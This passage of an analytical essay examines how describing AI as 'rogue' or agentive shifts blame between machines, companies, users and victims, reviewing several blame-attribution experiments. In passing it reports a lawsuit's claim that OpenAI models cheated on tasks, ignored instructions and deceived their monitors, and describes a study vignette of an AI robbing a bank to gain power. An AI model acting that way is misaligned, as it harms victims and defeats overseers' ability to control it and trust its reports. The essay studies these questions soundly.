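In both episodes, science fiction affected the public argument more than it affected the law. In 2017 the word "person" came with a proposal about who should pay, and the quarrel over the word overshadowed the more ordinary remedies proposed alongside it. In 2026 the word "rogue" came with no such proposal, and officials from both parties went straight to the company. All fifteen signatories of the August letter are Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) puts the science-fiction word in quotation marks in its headline and names OpenAI as the defendant.

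The officials' response is poor evidence of how other people assign blame. An attorney general's job is to find a defendant, and American law allows only people and organisations to be defendants. If it had recognised electronic persons with funds of their own, OpenAI's lawyers could at least have tried to shift liability to the system. Officials also had weeks to read reports, while most people saw only a headline. Experiments could test whether the word "rogue" leads those people to blame the company less.

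A company can also avoid blame with more technical language. OpenAI answered the lawsuit by describing its efforts to address "misaligned model activity", and complained that California was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The first phrase mentions no person or company, and the second makes misalignment sound like something that happens to the whole industry and that no company controls.

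But the same fact counts against the company. The word "misaligned" describes a model's behaviour and does not settle who is to blame for it. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, then OpenAI knew about it and chose to run such a model without its usual safeguards or proper oversight. The argument would be weaker against a company whose model misbehaved in a way nobody had seen before. In that case, strict liability would help the victim more than any inquiry into blame.

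Cools and Bonta both hold OpenAI responsible, but they disagree about the models. If the models only followed their instructions, OpenAI's mistake was to write bad instructions and leave a gap in its safeguards. In the complaint, Bonta makes the more serious accusation that OpenAI built and tested models that it knew "fail to follow instructions", cheat on tasks and deceive their monitors. That charge can succeed only if the models misbehaved.

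## Experiments on blaming machines and people

Critics of phrases such as "gone rogue" fear that people will explain away a harm by saying "the system decided", a phrase used in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, an article on how AI challenges human-centred ideas. Researchers have tested parts of this fear by giving people short stories about AI systems that cause harm and asking whom they blame. Some researchers changed what the machine did, while others changed only how they described it, and this difference greatly affects what the results can prove.

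### Three versions of a bank robbery

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, invented a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts and steals millions of dollars. They recruited about 160 people online in Britain and the United States, and each read one of three versions. In all three, a user called Henry Brown wants money for a political campaign.

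- **The user chooses the goal and the means.** Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- **The AI chooses the means.** Brown asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank.
- **The AI chooses both.** Brown only mentions his political plans. The AI works out that money would give it more influence, and robs the bank without any request.

Participants rated how much blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two scores did not have to add up to 100.

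| Version | Mean blame on the AI | Mean blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| AI chooses the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses both and seeks power | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed Brown 37 points less when the AI chose the means. But this is poor evidence that talk of independent machines leads us to excuse people, because Brown behaved differently too. He orders a robbery in the first version but makes a vague request in the second, for which he deserves less blame.

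The third version comes closest to the singularity narrative, because the machine has ambitions of its own. Its power-seeking added nothing to the blame on the AI and took almost nothing off Brown. The whole shift in blame had already appeared in the version where the machine picked a criminal way to do an ordinary job. This counts against the view of critics who think the frightening part of the story is what excuses people. With groups of this size, however, the true difference in Brown's blame could be as much as 13 points in either direction.

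Brown also did less in the third version, where he asked for nothing, but his average score stayed near 50. The ratings were more spread out than if participants had picked numbers at random, so many must have blamed him heavily while others hardly blamed him at all.

In a follow-up experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI told Brown to make money quickly, and Brown decided to hack the bank. He scored about 94 and the AI about 26. In the original story, the AI had scored 74 for making the same decision. Participants therefore did not treat the AI as the equal of a human criminal, even when it took the initiative.

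### Adding the people who built it

Those stories leave out the developer, the kind of omission Johnson and Verdicchio complain about. Carro and Lagnado included the developer in another experiment. In one version, the AI again chose to hack the bank, but its developer had failed to run proper security tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and Brown's at 36.4. They blamed the developer most even though the AI had acted on its own initiative, so if there is a responsibility gap in such cases, they did not see one.

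Brown's score was significantly lower, by 13 points, in the story with a developer than in the matching story without one. The AI's score was 5 points lower, but this difference was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The evidence for this is weak, because their further test found no reliable difference between the two decreases.

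The story with the developer also left out Brown's political campaign and added that he went grocery shopping while the AI worked. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, which had neither the campaign nor a developer, Brown scored 45. A fall from 45 to 36 in samples of this size could easily be due to chance. When Brown ordered the robbery outright, his score was almost the same without a developer (86.7) as with one (87.5), although this developer had known that the system could attack banks and released it anyway.

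Describing the machine in more technical terms lowered Brown's blame more than including the developer did. Another group read that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same vague request as before. Participants gave the tool a blame score of 79, the language model 70 and Brown 28. The technical description gave them a second machine to blame, whereas some critics of anthropomorphism hope that a plainer, more mechanical account of AI will return attention to people.

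### Mock jurors and the machine's share

A court that awards damages has to divide responsibility among people or companies that can pay. In a November study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as civil jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a diet plan that injured a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and the loss of business data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.

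Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one, and the AI received some fault in a quarter of all verdicts. Jurors blamed the AI in nearly 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and the lost data, where the researchers had written the scenario so that the company helped cause the harm. In the other two accidents, where the company had no such part, jurors blamed the AI in 16% and 10% of verdicts. So the lack of a company to blame was not the main reason jurors blamed the AI. One juror, however, did exactly what the critics fear, giving the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and seeing no reason to blame its company separately.

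Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three parties. Three jurors who had given identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript now disagreed with one another.

| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
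| Juror A, second verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second verdict | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's entire 15% to the company. Juror B kept the other three parties in the same proportions. Dividing each share by the remaining 85 points raises the victim's from 10% to 11.8%, the company's from 40% to 47.1% and the user's from 35% to 41.2%. Juror C lowered the company's share and raised the victim's and the user's.

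Everyone would agree that A moved no blame to the victim or the user and that C did. B is the hard case. Suppose a company ought to answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. Then all 15 points belonged to the company, and B passed 8 of them to the victim and the user. By this standard, jurors shifted blame in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If keeping the old proportions is the neutral choice, B shifted nothing. By that standard, jurors shifted blame in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (Two verdicts drop out because they had put all the fault on the AI, which left no proportions to keep.)

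The lower figure better measures a tendency to spare companies, since B still considered the company equally at fault relative to the others. The victim may care more about the higher figure. If the victim lost $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's own share of fault, the victim receives $90,000 under A's verdict, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

The design lacks a control group of jurors who never had the option of blaming the AI, so it is hard to tell whether that option changed the final verdicts, including those of jurors like C. Some people also change their numbers whenever they answer the same question twice.

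Nguyen and colleagues suggest changing the law so that if a company and a user were both careless with generative AI, the victim could recover the whole sum owed from either of them. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money, but not when they blame the victim instead.

Jurors who blamed the AI were not much more likely than others to see AI as human-like. Blaming the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with seeing AI as able to plan and control itself and 0.11 with seeing it as able to feel, and the true value of either could be zero. But the researchers asked about the AI systems that jurors used in daily life, not the ones in the stories. Two-thirds of participants gave those systems the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with blame.

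### Changing the description

In 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, which it had advertised as "not the product of a human mind", for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had produced the portrait. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code the collective had apparently reused, got nothing. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) modelled an experiment on the sale. Some participants read about an artist who used an AI system as a tool, and others about an AI system that was itself a kind of artist.

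The second description led participants to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Participants also divided $400,000 among the humans, as a payment if the picture had sold well or as a fine if it had broken copyright law. The second description led them to allocate a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist.

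Making the machine sound human therefore moved responsibility from the person who used it to the person who made it, rather than excusing people in general. A company such as OpenAI would normally welcome the opposite shift, towards its customers. In the Hugging Face incident, though, OpenAI had both built the models and run the test, so the result is no guide to how the word "rogue" affected blame there. Epstein and colleagues also point out that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in the language, and that they can't separate the effects.

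In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) varied the facts much less. They gave 122 American students a paragraph about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

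| | AI as the agent | AI as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Mean responsibility of the company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Mean responsibility of the AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |

Petersen and Almor conclude that describing an AI as an agent leads people to hold its company less responsible, whatever their experience with AI. On average, though, students held the company slightly more responsible when the AI was described as an agent. The conclusion comes from a statistical model that suits the skewed ratings and lets the effect of wording vary with a student's experience of AI. In such a model, the estimated effect of wording normally applies to people at one level of experience, not to everyone. It is easier to believe the finding that students who knew little about AI held the AI itself more responsible when the wording made it the agent.

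The experiment could have missed an effect on blame for the company, because with about 60 students for each version it would reliably detect only a difference of around 12 points. Both versions also end with the families preparing to sue the company, which reminds readers that somebody is answerable. A headline such as "OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own" has no such reminder, so a test that used headlines alone might find a larger effect.

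Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested a similar idea in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, with less success. They told some participants that a hospital's AI system had learned which patients to treat first without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, and it didn't change whom they blamed. A brief remark about how a machine learns is probably not enough to change what people already believe about machines.

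### Reasons for blaming a machine

That attempt was part of three experiments with 1,153 Americans. The experiments used stories in which an AI system either rejected a job applicant or decided that an emergency patient could wait. When the system's stated reason was the person's sex or race, participants put more blame on the developer and, to a lesser extent, on the firm or hospital that used the system, but hardly any more on the AI. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital.

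How much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed. Lima and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings and sorted the answers. Some wrote that the AI had made the judgement, while others replied that nobody can blame software or that it had only followed its programming. A model that included these reasons explained 44% of the variation in blame on the AI, compared with 3% without them. However, the reasons partly restate the ratings, as when someone gives the AI a high score and then writes "the system is to blame".

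People who stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This can be reconciled with the jurors charging the company less, because the two groups had different tasks. Lima and colleagues let people blame everyone as much as they liked, while the jurors had to divide 100% of the damages. The same person could be furious with both a machine and its maker, yet assign the maker a smaller share of the damages because the machine seemed partly at fault.

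*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment with 149 people that used real money to test whether individuals can avoid blame by hiding behind machines. The study started from a 2017 dispute over Lufthansa's fares, which rose after a rival went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms."

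Each participant solved ten puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. For some the substitute was another person, and for others it was an algorithm set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm were €0.44 better off than people who had failed by themselves. People who had relied on another person were only €0.10 better off, a difference that could have been chance. Feier and colleagues tested each gain separately but did not report testing whether the first was reliably larger than the second. If the effect is real, it can occur without a story about a machine with a mind, because this algorithm only solved puzzles.

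In other settings, using a machine can make a person look worse. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with representative samples in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. British participants blamed people more for producing something harmful with a language model than for producing it without one. Perhaps participants saw using the language model as a shortcut and using the puzzle-solving algorithm as sensible delegation, but neither experiment can settle this.

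### Testing the narrative itself

Most of these experiments used invented cases, and most participants were students or members of online panels, largely in Britain and the United States. The stories were also unrealistically clear. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI had decided to rob the bank, whereas in the Hugging Face incident people disagreed about how independently the models had acted.

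A more serious limit is that none of these researchers showed people the singularity narrative and then measured whom they blamed. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of seeing AI as human-like, and that active verbs can make AI sound like somebody acting on purpose. This habit may plausibly change how people assign blame, but the mock jurors' weak correlations are a reason not to assume that it does.

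Researchers could adapt the method of Hoes and Gilardi, who gave people headlines about extinction and measured their concern about present harms. The researchers could assign people at random to three groups and send each group a few articles a week for a month. One group would read about machines that improve themselves and escape control. A second would read equally frightening articles about AI disasters caused by careless companies, and a third would read about something else. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether the narrative had changed people's judgement or whether any alarming news about AI would have done the same.

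A week later, all participants would read the same short report of a new incident, checked for accuracy by an outsider. Half of each group would see a headline saying that an AI had gone rogue, and the other half would see one saying that a company had lost control of its AI. The researchers would first ask an open question about who was to blame, because listing the AI as an option would imply that it can be blamed. Participants would then give separate ratings and decide how to collect a sum of money from the people and companies involved. In the two experiments that asked about a developer or an AI company, individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 23 points. If that held here, about 330 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between groups in how much they blamed the company.

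If readers of the singularity articles blamed the company less than readers of the equally frightening articles did, the critics would have the evidence they now lack. If they blamed the AI more and the company just as much, the narrative would be changing how people talk about machines without leading them to excuse anyone. They might also blame the company more, because after a month of reading about machines that escape, they may feel that the whole industry had enough warning.
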